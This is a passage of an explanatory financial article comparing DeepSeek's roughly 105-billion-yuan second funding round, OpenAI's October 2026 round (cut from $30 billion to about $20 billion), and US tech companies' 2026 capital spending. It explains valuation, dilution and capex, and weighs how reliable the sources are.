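# DeepSeek's second funding round of 2026 compared with OpenAI's October round and US technology companies' capital spending

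## The three sums and the terms needed to read them

DeepSeek and OpenAI build large AI models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, and in October 2026 both were raising money from private investors. On 22 October Bloomberg News put DeepSeek's funding round at 100 billion yuan, about $15 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Bloomberg Reports DeepSeek Round at 100 Billion Yuan, About Twice June Raise* (2026). Eight days later, according to Dina's *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the target for its round from $30 billion to about $20 billion. The third sum is an estimate by ICICI Bank Research, the research arm of an Indian bank, that five US technology companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) would spend $729 billion in 2026 on data centres, chips and other long-lasting equipment.

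The two rounds are in the tens of billions of dollars, and the US companies' capital spending is in the hundreds of billions. A closer comparison is difficult because the figures measure different things. DeepSeek's 100 billion yuan is the reported size of a share sale, OpenAI's $20 billion is the amount it was hoping to raise, and the $729 billion is one year's capital spending by five companies that already have large businesses.

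### The companies

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades using mathematical models. Liang Wenfeng founded both. The lab became widely known at the start of 2025 with R1, an open-source model, and released its V4 models in 2026, according to China Money Network's *DeepSeek Nears $12 Billion Funding Round Supported by Tencent and CATL* (2026). It first raised outside money earlier in 2026, so the October round is its second.

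OpenAI makes ChatGPT. It sells subscriptions to the chatbot and charges businesses to use its models. Like DeepSeek, it is a private company, meaning its shares do not trade on a stock exchange, though Dina reports that it plans to list in 2027.

Training and running such models takes a lot of computing power, or compute, most of it from specialised chips in very large data centres. A hyperscaler is a company that runs data centres on that scale, for its own services and for rent. Sources use the term loosely. BNN Bloomberg's *Citigroup forecasts Big Tech's AI spending to cross US$2.8 trillion by 2029* (2025) uses it to mean data centre operators, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet, while S&P Global (2026) groups the same five companies as ICICI under the label "Hyper 5". Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (through Google) and Oracle rent computers to other firms. Meta has built mostly for its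 own services, such as Facebook and Instagram, but belongs in the group because of how much it builds.

### How a private funding round runs

A listed company that wants more money can sell new shares on the open market at a price anyone can look up. A private company has to find buyers and agree a price with them. A funding round is that sale: the company issues new shares to a group of investors on agreed terms, and the money goes to the company. (When employees or early backers sell shares they already own, the money goes to them, and the company is no richer.)

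A funding round starts with a target, which is the amount the company is seeking rather than money it has received. The target can change during talks. DeepSeek's roughly doubled, while OpenAI's fell by a third. During the talks, investors examine the business and negotiate the price of the shares and the rights attached to them. Usually one or two large investors lead the round by settling the main terms, and the others join on those terms. Investors from the United Arab Emirates led OpenAI's round alongside Coatue, a US investment firm, according to HedgeCo.Net's *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026).

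Investors then make commitments, which are promises to invest a stated sum. How binding a commitment is depends on what the investor has signed. Until the investor signs, it is closer to an expression of interest, and the investor can reduce it or withdraw. The Financial Times reported that some of OpenAI's prospective backers reduced their commitments when AI shares fell in late October.

At the first close, the first group of investors signs and commits its money. The company may then keep the round open for others, normally on the same terms, until a final close ends the sale. Companies like this arrangement because other investors are easier to persuade once the first group has signed. OpenAI set 30 October as the deadline for investors to commit, and planned to let wealthy individuals buy in afterwards at the same valuation.

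Investors pay at the close or after it. They may pay everything at once, or in instalments that depend on dates or on conditions the company has to meet. A company can therefore announce that it has "raised" a sum before it has received all of the money.

These stages explain how several figures for one round can circulate at once without any of them being wrong. At the start of November 2026 there were four for OpenAI's round: the $30 billion it first sought, its new target of $20 billion, a first close that the Financial Times expected to be below $20 billion, and about $11 billion secured so far, a figure HedgeCo.Net took from press reports. Only the $11 billion is close to the amount OpenAI could count on.

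### Valuation and the share sold

The price that investors agree on also puts a value on the whole company. Suppose an invented company has 8 million shares, and investors agree to pay $10 for each new one. Before the sale the company is worth $80 million on those terms, its pre-money valuation. It sells 2 million new shares and receives $20 million. There are now 10 million shares at $10 each, and the post-money valuation, the value of the whole company once the new money is counted in, is $100 million. The new investors own 2 million shares out of 10 million:

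share sold = sum raised ÷ post-money valuation = $20 million ÷ $100 million = 20%

Dividing by the pre-money figure would wrongly give 25%. The mistake is easy to make because news reports often cite "a valuation" without specifying whether it is pre-money or post-money. HedgeCo.Net specifies that OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation is post-money.

A founder who owned half of the invented company before the sale still has the same 4 million shares, but they are now 40% of the total. This reduction in percentage ownership is called dilution, and existing owners accept it in exchange for the new money. If the round had raised only $10 million at the same $10 a share, the company would have issued 1 million shares, the post-money valuation would have been $90 million and the new investors would have owned about 11%.

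If a company has not published how much new investors paid, readers can estimate it by multiplying the investors' stake by the post-money valuation.

Post-money valuations deserve some caution. The company in the example received $20 million, and the other $80 million is the newest share price multiplied by the number of shares that nobody sold. New investors in private companies also often get better terms than existing owners, such as the right to get their money back first if the company is sold at a low price, but the calculation prices every share as if it carried the same rights.

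### Capital expenditure

Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on assets that last for years. For a hyperscaler, these are mainly land, buildings, chips, servers, and power and cooling equipment. Capex excludes running costs such as wages and electricity bills.

Accountants separate the two because a long-lived asset produces value over several years. If a company pays $10 billion for servers that it expects to use for five years, its capex this year is $10 billion, but its accounts spread the cost over the five years, at $2 billion a year if divided evenly. A company that is building fast can therefore spend far more cash in a year than it deducts when calculating its profit.

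Companies report capex by quarter and by year, and each year's figure is new spending. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts this spending at $97 billion in 2020 and $416 billion in 2025, then $777 billion for 2026 and about $1.1 trillion for 2027. Published counts differ, and Vanguard's 2026 figure is higher than ICICI's. Some widely quoted figures cover several years. Citigroup's forecast of more than $2.8 trillion, reported by BNN Bloomberg, covers AI infrastructure spending through 2029, so it is not comparable with a single year's capex or a single funding round.

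Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) compared the 2026 spending plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, then about $650 billion, with the $4.3 trillion a year that the whole US economy was investing in offices, factories, machinery and software. The comparison is slightly inexact because the four companies also build abroad. Together with Oracle, they accounted for 30% of all capital expenditure in 2025 by companies in the S&P 500, the index of large US listed companies. S&P Global puts the share at 13% in 2020, and analysts forecast that it will reach 52% by 2028.

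A funding round, by contrast, brings money in once, and the company may spend it over several years on whatever it likes or leave some of it in the bank. Suppose another invented company raises $12 billion and spends $4 billion a year for three years. Each year, $1 billion goes on its own chips, $2 billion on renting computers from a hyperscaler and $1 billion on staff. Only the chips count as capex, so its capex is $1 billion a year. Comparing the $12 billion with a hyperscaler's annual capex would mean comparing three years of general spending with one year of equipment purchases.

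The $2 billion rent in that example is income for the hyperscaler, which has already bought the computers and counted them in its own capex. Adding the AI company's round to the hyperscaler's capex would therefore count some of the same machines twice.

How DeepSeek and OpenAI will spend their money is only partly known. Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek is putting more into AI data centres, which would be capex if it owns them, but the company has not disclosed how it will divide the new funds. Dina writes that OpenAI's deal with its Emirati investors would give it an option to lease new computing capacity in the region. Such rent would not ordinarily appear in OpenAI's own capex.

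### Yuan and dollars

The October reports on DeepSeek imply an exchange rate of about 6.7 yuan to the dollar. EconoTimes converts 100 billion yuan to $15 billion (6.67 yuan to the dollar) and the 50 billion yuan of DeepSeek's June round to $7.4 billion (6.76). A month later, Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) converted the same 100 billion yuan to $14.9 billion (6.71). These rates differ because the dollar figures are rounded. All conversions below use 6.7.

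Converting yuan to dollars at the market exchange rate is the right way to measure how much the money can buy in imported chips. It is a poorer guide to what the money buys inside China, where DeepSeek pays its engineers in yuan.

### How firmly the figures stand

Almost all published information about the size of the two rounds comes from unnamed sources. For DeepSeek, Bloomberg cited people familiar with the talks. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and EconoTimes found no announcement on DeepSeek's news page. For OpenAI, the Financial Times cited people with knowledge of the matter. Dina, writing in The Next Web, notes that the publication had not independently verified the story.

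Many outlets carried both stories, but most were repeating the same one or two reports, so the wide coverage is weaker confirmation than it seems. Reporting from a second newsroom with its own sources is more useful. CNBC confirmed OpenAI's lower target the day after the Financial Times published it, and the Wall Street Journal separately heard that the company had raised less than half of the original $30 billion. The Journal also reported that the battery maker CATL and the internet company Tencent were taking part in DeepSeek's round. Even so, people who talk to reporters during a negotiation often have a stake in the outcome. A company benefits if its round looks oversubscribed, while an investor who wants a lower price benefits if demand looks weak.

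Public records now confirm that DeepSeek's round took place, but the figure of about 100 billion yuan still comes from press reports. On 20 November Yicai Global reported that updated company registration records showed the investors, grouped in a partnership that holds 17.3% of DeepSeek after the round. The capital filing does not give the amount raised, and DeepSeek had not disclosed it by then.

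The capex figure has a different weakness, because part of it is a forecast. The five US companies are listed and have to publish their spending each quarter, but 2026 was not over when ICICI made its estimate. The general size is still reliable. Guidance from Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon, meaning the companies' own public forecasts, came to between $720 billion and $740 billion at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026). That range leaves out Oracle, which suggests that $729 billion for all five is, if anything, low.

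OpenAI's $20 billion is the least settled of the three sums. In early November, a person familiar with the deal said the round was still open and its terms could change. On 2 December, Kitson (2026) wrote in *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* that the company was having significant difficulty closing the round, with backers worried about the valuation.

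## DeepSeek's second round: from 50 billion to about 105 billion yuan

### The first outside round, June 2026

DeepSeek took no outside money for its first three years. High-Flyer paid for the research and the computers, and in 2024 Liang Wenfeng told an interviewer that he had no short-term plans to raise funds. By spring 2026, larger companies were hiring his researchers away. DeepSeek's employees held share options, but no outsider had bought a share, so nobody knew what the options were worth. *DeepSeek融资1000亿，距离上市更近一步* (2026), a history of both rounds by the Chinese newsletter 动察Beating, describes the first round largely as a way to price the options. DeepSeek also needed money for computing capacity, as Reuters reported in May.

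In early June Reuters' sources expected a round of about 50 billion yuan at a post-money valuation of 350 to 400 billion, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek in talks to raise $7 billion from Tencent, CATL* (2026). China Money Network gives the valuation as $52–59 billion. Liang was to put in 20 billion yuan, Tencent 10 billion and CATL 5 billion. According to 动察Beating, the remaining sums were about 3 billion each from NetEase, JD.com and the investment firms IDG Capital and Monolith, 1.5 billion each from the investment firms Loyal Valley and Shixiang, and about 1 billion from a national fund for the AI industry. These add up to 51 billion yuan, only 31 billion of it from investors other than Liang.

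DeepSeek never announced the round, but some of its investors had to. In July a listed luggage maker, Anhui Korrun, told its stock exchange that a Monolith fund it had joined had paid 2.9 billion yuan for an indirect 0.8265% of DeepSeek:

2.9 billion ÷ 0.008265 = about 351 billion yuan

AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026), a Reuters story whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars, cautions that the filing does not specify whether the shares were new or carried special rights. The implied valuation therefore reflects the price of only one transaction. A second listed company, Jiuan Medical, disclosed an investment of 750 million yuan for a stake of roughly 0.21%, which implies a valuation of about 357 billion yuan. Both valuations are near the bottom of the range Reuters had reported.

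The company registration records, updated in July to show the first round's investors, also mostly fit. *DeepSeek估值超3200亿元 一纸公告揭开阵容豪华的间接投资人* (叶, 2026) lists the new shareholders as a partnership with 8.52% and the national AI fund with 0.28%. Together they hold 8.8% of the company, worth about 31 billion yuan at the Korrun price, which matches the outsiders' money but doesn't account for Liang's 20 billion. Liang's direct stake fell from 34% to 31%, in the same proportion as the other existing shareholder's. His money may have gone in earlier or on different terms. Either way, dividing the 51 billion yuan by the valuation is not a reliable way to find the share sold.

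### The second round by date

On 15 July, four weeks after investors had paid for the first round, Reuters reported that DeepSeek was planning another of up to 50 billion yuan at a valuation of about 500 billion. A person close to the company confirmed the next day that a second round had begun, according to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek估值超3500亿元！开润股份间接入股* (2026). 动察Beating gives a much lower figure for the same weeks, at least 10 billion yuan. Both could be right, since the first figure is a maximum and the second a minimum.

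At the end of July, DeepSeek verbally told several investors to hold off signing. Remarks from a closed meeting with first-round investors had leaked and spread widely, and Liang wanted a quieter negotiation. Talks resumed in August with a target of 50 billion yuan, but some firms that had taken part in July never heard about the restart.

On 24 September, The Information's *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising* still put the target for the round at $7.5 billion, or about 50 billion yuan.

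On 6 October, Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that DeepSeek was close to securing at least 80 billion yuan. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly nears $12 billion funding round backed by Tencent and CATL* (2026) adds that the total could approach 100 billion yuan, based on signed term sheets. A term sheet sets out the main terms of an investment but usually does not bind the investor to go through with it. DeepSeek did not respond to Bloomberg during the public holiday.

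The 100 billion yuan figure appeared on 22 October, when sources told both Bloomberg and The Information that DeepSeek had raised the money. Reuters could not immediately verify Bloomberg's report, but its own two sources said DeepSeek was still finalising a round of about 100 billion yuan, which would close within days and whose terms could change, according to China Daily's *DeepSeek nears $15 billion funding round backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026).

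On 30 October, The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* gave an itemised account of the round, based on details the publication had obtained. The total was 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) from nearly 30 investors. The earlier figure of 100 billion was a round number, so the two are consistent.

The second round was about twice as large as the first, which raised 51 billion yuan. But there is no sign that Liang put money into the second, so outside investment more than tripled, from 31 billion yuan to 105.5 billion.

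### Why the round doubled

The Information's sources gave two reasons, which 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026) summarises. The first is the price of Nvidia chips. US export controls restrict sales of advanced chips to China, and memory chips were scarce everywhere. Over the four months of the talks, the price in China of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips rose from about 15 million yuan to 19 million, more than five times the price in most other countries.

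That is a rise of 27%, which is too small to explain why the round doubled. Even if DeepSeek had meant to spend all 50 billion yuan on such servers, buying the same number at the new price would have taken about 63 billion, leaving about 42 billion of the increase unexplained.

DeepSeek also wanted a reserve in case the AI boom turned out to be a bubble and money became harder to raise. Two other Chinese model developers, MiniMax and Zhipu, had already listed in Hong Kong, and their shares fell sharply, partly because early investors became free to sell. Zhipu's shares fell 84%, from a peak of HK$2,980 on 22 June to HK$484.80 on 20 October.

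China Money Network, following Bloomberg, attributes the growth of the round to a surge in investor demand after DeepSeek introduced its latest model, probably V4.1 Flash, which came out on 10 September. Liang had also told investors that revenue was running at $1 billion a year, more than double the rate of a few months earlier, and that a price rise had not driven customers away.

The two accounts are compatible. Bloomberg's explains why the extra money was available, and The Information's explains why DeepSeek wanted it. Unusually, the pre-money valuation stayed at about 500 billion yuan while the target doubled. With demand that strong, a company would normally ask for a higher price per share. DeepSeek sold more shares instead, which further diluted existing owners. A 50 billion yuan round would have reduced their combined stake by 9.1% (50 ÷ 550), and the actual round reduced it by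 17.4% (105.5 ÷ 605.5).

DeepSeek used its bargaining power to be selective about investors and firm on terms. 杨 (2026), in *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地*, reports for the STAR Market Daily that the company vetted investors and turned some away, gave them little information about itself, and left almost no room to negotiate. First-round investors had priority. Some would-be investors calculated their returns after tax and other costs and decided to wait.

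### What the registration records prove

DeepSeek's operating company registered Hangzhou Chengyan, the second-round investors' partnership, as a shareholder with 17.265% on 17 November, according to records that Yicai Global reported on 20 November. The partnership took in 31 new partners, three of them CATL funds, which is consistent with The Information's count of nearly 30 investors.

杨 published each partner's percentage. The records don't include the real prices of these stakes, but Tencent reportedly invested 10 billion yuan. If that paid for its 9.5653% of the partnership, the whole partnership cost about 104.5 billion yuan, and each other partner's payment can be calculated from its percentage.

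| Investor | First round, reported (billion yuan) | Second round, reported (billion yuan) | Share of the second-round partnership | Sum implied by that share (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 10 | 10 | 9.57% | 10.0 |
| CATL, its funds and chairman | 5 | 10 | 9.57% | 10.0 |
| China Mobile | none | 2–8 | 7.65% | 8.0 |
| CITIC Securities | none | 2–8 | 7.65% | 8.0 |
| Monolith | 3 | 7.5 | 7.17% | 7.5 |
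| Fund linked to China Life | none | 2–8 | 4.78% | 5.0 |
| Boyu Capital | none | 3.5 | 3.35% | 3.5 |
| IDG Capital | 3 | about 3.5 | 3.32% | 3.5 |
| China Telecom | none | 2–8 | 2.87% | 3.0 |
| Meituan, vivo, Midea (each) | none | 1–3 | 2.87% | 3.0 |
| NetEase | 3 | not given | 2.39% | 2.5 |
| Xiaohongshu, Geely (each) | none | 1–3 | 0.96% | 1.0 |

The implied sums for Monolith and Boyu match the figures The Information reported three weeks before the records became public, and all the others fall within its ranges, which is good evidence that its itemised account was accurate. The records also contradict a rumour 动察Beating had heard, that Liang set a minimum of 5 billion yuan for direct investors, because most of the 31 partners appear to have put in less.

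The filing does not include the amount raised. The sums it lists are misleading, because a Chinese company's registered capital is a nominal figure that excludes whatever investors pay above the nominal price. DeepSeek's registered capital rose from 16.4 million yuan to 19.9 million, a tiny fraction of what the company raised. At the partnership level, 钛媒体's *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地* gives Tencent's registered contribution as 329 million yuan, about a thirtieth of its reported investment.

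The proportions are still useful, because new shares stand in the same ratio to old shares as new money does to the pre-money valuation. Registered capital went up by 21.1%. With a pre-money valuation of 500 billion yuan:

21.1% × 500 billion = 105.5 billion yuan

This matches The Information's total to the decimal. The check is not fully independent, because the 500 billion valuation also comes from unnamed sources, and a different valuation would give a different sum. A second check relies on a public disclosure instead. Perfect World, a listed games company, disclosed on 22 October that a Monolith fund it had joined had finished raising 7.52 billion yuan. That fund holds 7.174% of the partnership. If it put nearly all its money into DeepSeek, the whole partnership cost at most about 105 billion yuan.

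The records show less about who is behind the partners. The Information had listed the memory-chip maker CXMT and its chairman, Zhu Yiming, among the investors. CXMT is not on the partner list, though GigaDevice, another chip company that Zhu chairs, is. The chipmaker SMIC appears only through a linked fund. Monolith's fund alone has 13 listed companies behind it, including the video site Bilibili and the drinks chain Mixue. In November, The Information's *Alice Huang’s Companies Invested in DeepSeek, Promising Nvidia Chips* reported, citing three people, that companies tied to Alice Huang, who is reportedly in a relationship with Nvidia's Jensen Huang, had also recently invested. The partner list alone cannot confirm or rule this out.

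### State money and control

State-owned investors supplied about 27% of the second round, The Information reported, compared with 2% of the first. The 2% was the national AI fund's 1 billion yuan out of 51 billion. The fund put in another 1 billion in the second round, and the increase came from much larger state companies.

The partner list allows a rough check of The Information's figure. The implied investments of China Mobile, CITIC Securities, the China Life fund, China Telecom and two vehicles of the investment bank CICC total about 26 billion yuan. Adding the national AI fund brings the total to 27 billion, or 26% of the round, and adding the SMIC-linked fund brings the share to 27%. The Information may have counted different investors, but its figure is plausible.

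The 2% for the first round is probably a little low, because state money also came in through private funds. 叶 found that state-backed investors held about a fifth of the Monolith fund from that round, or roughly 600 million yuan. Including them would raise the first round's share to about 3%. State money also came into the second round through private funds, so its true share may be above 27%.

The terms give only limited support to the view that the state is buying influence over DeepSeek. 郑 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* that investors in the partnership have no votes. They are limited partners, who own an economic share while a managing partner makes the decisions. The managing partner is a company 99% owned by Liang, and it kept control even though its own share of the partnership fell from 83% to 0.0001% when the investors came in. The first round worked the same way,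 through a partnership whose name differs from the second one's by a single character. Only the national AI fund got shares with votes, and its stake is well under 1%. One state investor stayed out of the second round because its rules barred it from investing through such a structure.

After the first round, Liang's direct stake and that of Ningbo Chengen, an older partnership through which he holds more shares, totaled 91%. The new shares reduce that to about 75%. State companies may still have informal influence as customers, telecoms operators or companies with close ties to regulators, but that influence does not come from their shares.

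### The valuation, and whether the money has arrived

Press reports give the post-money valuation as 615.5 billion yuan ($91.7 billion), about 10 billion yuan more than the other figures imply. A pre-money valuation of 500 billion yuan plus 105.5 billion of new money makes 605.5 billion. In the registration records, 104.5 billion yuan bought 17.265% of the company, which also implies a valuation of about 605 billion. The published figure may be an error, or it may include something the records omit, such as employee options. The gap is under 2%, and the valuation is a little over $90 billion either way.

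In June, investors valued DeepSeek at about 351 billion yuan, including the money they put in. Four months later, new investors accepted a valuation of 500 billion yuan before their investment, 42% more. That is a high price for the current business. At $1 billion a year of revenue, or 6.7 billion yuan, DeepSeek is valued at about 90 times sales once the new money is included. From January to July it took in only 475 million yuan and lost 715 million, according to figures 动察Beating takes from foreign media.

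It is less certain whether investors have paid for the second round than how large the round is. A stock-exchange filing showed that investors in the first round had paid by 17 June, but no comparable document has appeared for the second. 红星资本局's *31家出资主体现身，DeepSeek第二轮融资落地，或创国内AI行业最高纪录* (2026) describes the round as closed, which would normally mean that the shares and at least the first payments had changed hands. The registration of the new partners also suggests that they have signed binding agreements, since companies rarely register shareholders before then. Neither shows that DeepSeek has received all 105.5 billion yuan. Chinese companies can register capital that shareholders have promised but not yet paid. Judging by how quickly investors paid in June, most of the money has probably arrived.

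### Plans for a listing in Shanghai

DeepSeek is preparing to sell shares to the public on the STAR Market, the Shanghai Stock Exchange's board for technology companies. Liang told first-round investors that he had not founded the company to list it. By mid-July, however, people familiar with the matter had told Reuters that DeepSeek aimed to file for an initial public offering (IPO) before the end of the year. The person close to the company who confirmed the second round that week thought a year-end filing was undecided.

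In late August DeepSeek approached accountants and investment banks about an IPO. In September Reuters reported that it had hired CITIC Securities to prepare the listing, with the date, valuation and size still open, and a source later confirmed the hiring to the newspaper National Business Daily. Later that month Yan Wentao, a former partner at the venture arm of the investment firm Hillhouse, became chief financial officer, a post that had been empty since DeepSeek's founding. In mid-November DeepSeek still planned to file by the end of 2026 and list in 2027, according to *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？* (刘, 2026). CITIC Securities is preparing the IPO and, through a subsidiary, is also one of the second round's largest investors.

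Even if DeepSeek lists, the new investors could not sell soon. Under the Chinese securities regulator's rules, anyone who buys shares in the 12 months before a company files must hold them for 36 months. If DeepSeek files this year, second-round investors have to wait until late 2029 to sell. First-round investors also promised to hold for five years. 动察Beating takes that to mean they cannot sell until 2031, while 智东西 reports that the promise lapses if the company lists sooner, in which case the regulator's rule would prevent them from selling until mid-2029.

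An IPO prospectus in China normally sets out a company's recent share sales, including the price, along with audited accounts. DeepSeek's would show how much of the 105.5 billion yuan had been paid in, and probably how Liang's 20 billion entered the company.

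## OpenAI's October round: from $30 billion to $20 billion

### The $122 billion round of March 2026

In March 2026, OpenAI closed what may be the largest private funding round ever, with $122 billion of commitments at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Fast Company Middle East's *OpenAI closes $122 billion funding round at $852 billion valuation*. It had announced a target of $110 billion in February. Uber raised roughly $20 billion in all its years as a private company, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), about the same as OpenAI's reduced target for its October round.

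Three investors supplied most of the March money. Amazon committed about $50 billion, the chipmaker Nvidia $30 billion and the Japanese technology investor SoftBank about $30 billion, which together make up the $110 billion February target. The other backers, including Microsoft, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Abu Dhabi's state-backed fund MGX, together put in about $12 billion.

OpenAI's $30 billion target for the autumn round was more ambitious than it looks next to the $122 billion round in March. Amazon and Nvidia supply AI companies with rented computers and chips, so part of what they invest can come back to them as sales. Investment funds don't have that extra reason to buy OpenAI's shares. Press reports don't name Amazon or Nvidia among the autumn investors, so OpenAI was asking mainly funds and wealthy families for the $30 billion. In March, backers other than Amazon,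 Nvidia and SoftBank had supplied about $12 billion, at a much lower price. The comparison is rough, because SoftBank is also expected to join the autumn round.

The $122 billion was also a total of promises, as Peers stressed in *OpenAI's Fundraising; The (Dismal) IPO Class of 2021* when OpenAI announced it. The total does not show how much was conditional or due later, but OpenAI's cash balance gives a rough minimum for what arrived. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the company had raised a total of more than $180 billion by September, which leaves about $60 billion from before the March round. OpenAI burned $8 billion in 2025 and held more than $100 billion at the end of September 2026, according to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. It therefore can't have started 2026 with much more than $50 billion. Unless it borrowed a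 great deal, investors had paid in at least $50 billion of the March money by the end of September, and probably well over that, because OpenAI spent heavily during the year.

### The autumn round by date

In June OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO, which let the US securities regulator review its documents before the public saw them. It expected to list in 2026 but later moved the date to the first half of 2027. 金融界's *OpenAI完成约110亿美元新一轮融资首轮交割 估值达1.25万亿美元* (2026) describes the autumn round as a way to raise money after that delay.

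In September OpenAI set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, according to six people who spoke to the Financial Times. *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) summarises their account. By 22 October the company had lowered the valuation by 11%, to $1.25 trillion, but kept the $30 billion target. On 30 October, the deadline for investors to commit, the Financial Times reported that the target had also fallen, to about $20 billion.

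The Emirati group that includes MGX led the round with Coatue, and the Financial Times expected the group to invest the most. The newspaper also named three US venture capital firms, Founders Fund, Sequoia Capital and Andreessen Horowitz, and added SoftBank in December.

| Date (2026) | Target | Valuation | Raised so far, according to press reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | $30 billion | at least $1.4 trillion | nothing yet |
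| 22 October | $30 billion | $1.25 trillion | no figure |
| 30 October | about $20 billion | $1.25 trillion | about $11 billion |
| 6 November | up to $20 billion | $1.25 trillion | about $11 billion, in OpenAI's account |
| 12 November | no figure | $1.25 trillion | $15 billion, in a post citing CNBC |
| 1 December | up to $20 billion | $1.25 trillion | about $11 billion |

The Wall Street Journal first reported the $11 billion figure. Коммерсантъ's *OpenAI привлекла лишь $11 млрд из целевых $30 млрд в последнем раунде* (2026), a Russian summary of the Journal's report, adds that OpenAI told shareholders it would seek the rest over the following weeks from wealthy individuals and family offices, which are firms that manage one rich family's money. The first close brought in about $11 billion, the same sum as the commitments at the deadline. The Financial Times had expected it to fall short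 of $20 billion. Investors had wired the money to OpenAI by Friday 6 November, according to anonymous sources cited by 金融界. Wealthy investors would have to supply most of the missing $9 billion.

OpenAI declined to comment on that report, but its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, soon said that the round was still open and that its valuation was nearly 50% higher than in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Ongoing Raise Carries a Valuation Nearly 50% Above March* (2026). Her statement supports the valuation of $1.25 trillion, which is 1.47 times March's $852 billion, but the figure for the amount raised still comes only from unnamed sources.

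Sources disagree about whether the $1.25 trillion valuation includes the new money. 杨 says it does not, while HedgeCo.Net calls it a post-money figure. Either way, $20 billion would buy about 1.6% of OpenAI. The March investors bought about 14%, if the $852 billion valuation included their money.

One report suggests that the round grew to $15 billion in November. On 12 November, 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) reproduced a social media post that credited the figure to CNBC. This is weak evidence, and on 1 December the Financial Times still put the sum secured at about $11 billion. The higher figure may include money that investors had promised but not yet paid. If it was right, OpenAI was three-quarters of the way to its reduced target of $20 billion.

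By 2 December the round had not closed. OpenAI had given investors more time and was still seeking up to $20 billion at the $1.25 trillion valuation. It was counting on wealthy investors to fill the gap, but a financial adviser told the Financial Times that none of his or her wealthy clients wanted to take part, and that there had been "lots of arm twisting" of existing investors. One adviser's clients are a small sample of these wealthy investors.

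### Why investors held back

The stock market was falling as the deadline arrived. Alphabet's shares fell 12% on Thursday 29 October after its results, and the Nasdaq, an index with many large technology companies, fell 2.9% the next day, according to Dina. Коммерсантъ also mentions weak results from Amazon and Intel. Investors had to decide on OpenAI in the same week that their other technology shares lost value, and some reduced their commitments.

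The sell-off explains those late reductions better than it explains the rest. OpenAI had cut its valuation eight days before the deadline, ahead of that week's falls. By the Friday evening the Nasdaq was 7.8% below its record close of 6 October, and about 5 percentage points of that fall had come before Friday. The available reports also show little or no new money in November, when some investors should have come back if one bad week were the whole problem.

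A broader explanation is that investors doubted whether spending on AI would pay off. 金融界 links the smaller round to worries about the industry's capital spending, after the largest US companies forecast further increases. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) also cites fear of tighter regulation after the Democrats won the November midterm elections, but their victory came too late to affect the October deadline.

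Investors kept putting money into AI despite these doubts. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models and OpenAI's closest rival, listed on the Nasdaq in November in the largest IPO ever. It raised more than $100 billion according to Faisal, or $81 billion according to Landymore. Even the lower figure is nine times OpenAI's shortfall. DeepSeek's round doubled in the same autumn, but this is weaker evidence about OpenAI's difficulties because DeepSeek raised money mainly from Chinese investors.

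Anthropic's listing could also have hurt OpenAI directly by competing for the same money. The two companies draw on similar investors, and OpenAI wanted to close its round before Anthropic listed. A fund saving cash for Anthropic's IPO had less to invest in OpenAI in October. It could also expect to sell Anthropic's shares on the open market, while OpenAI's would be hard to sell until its own listing in 2027. OpenAI probably lost some commitments as a result, but it is hard to say how many, because the funds that bought Anthropic's shares in November had then spent the money and could not easily return to OpenAI.

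The second effect was on the price. Anthropic's public filing in late October gave investors detailed accounts to compare with OpenAI's, and its listing then showed what public investors would pay for a similar company. In early September they had expected Anthropic to list at up to $2 trillion. It listed at $1.5 trillion, and by 2 December its valuation had fallen to $1.4 trillion, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*.

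| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, second quarter of 2026 | $6.7 billion | $11.6 billion |
| Revenue, third quarter | about $10 billion | nearly $17 billion |
| Operating loss, third quarter | about $13.5 billion | $567 million |
| Valuation at the start of December | $1.25 trillion | $1.4 trillion |
| Valuation divided by four times third-quarter revenue | 31 | 21 |

OpenAI was asking for a valuation only 11% below Anthropic's, although it had about 40% less revenue and a loss more than 20 times as large. One investor in both companies told the Financial Times that "they do not deserve to be within 20 per cent of one another." At Anthropic's ratio of valuation to revenue, OpenAI would be worth about $820 billion, slightly less than its March valuation.

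Both companies' revenue grew by about 50% from the second quarter to the third, so faster recent growth doesn't explain OpenAI's higher ratio. Its case for the price therefore depends on future growth. OpenAI has told investors to expect revenue of $35 billion in 2026 and $105 billion in 2027. The $1.25 trillion price is about 12 times the 2027 forecast, which is a far less demanding ratio.

Reaching $105 billion would take fast growth for another year. OpenAI expects almost $13 billion of revenue in the fourth quarter of 2026, up 30% on the third. If revenue then rose by 30% in every quarter of 2027, the four quarters would come to about $105 billion:

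13 × (1.3 + 1.3² + 1.3³ + 1.3⁴) = 104.6

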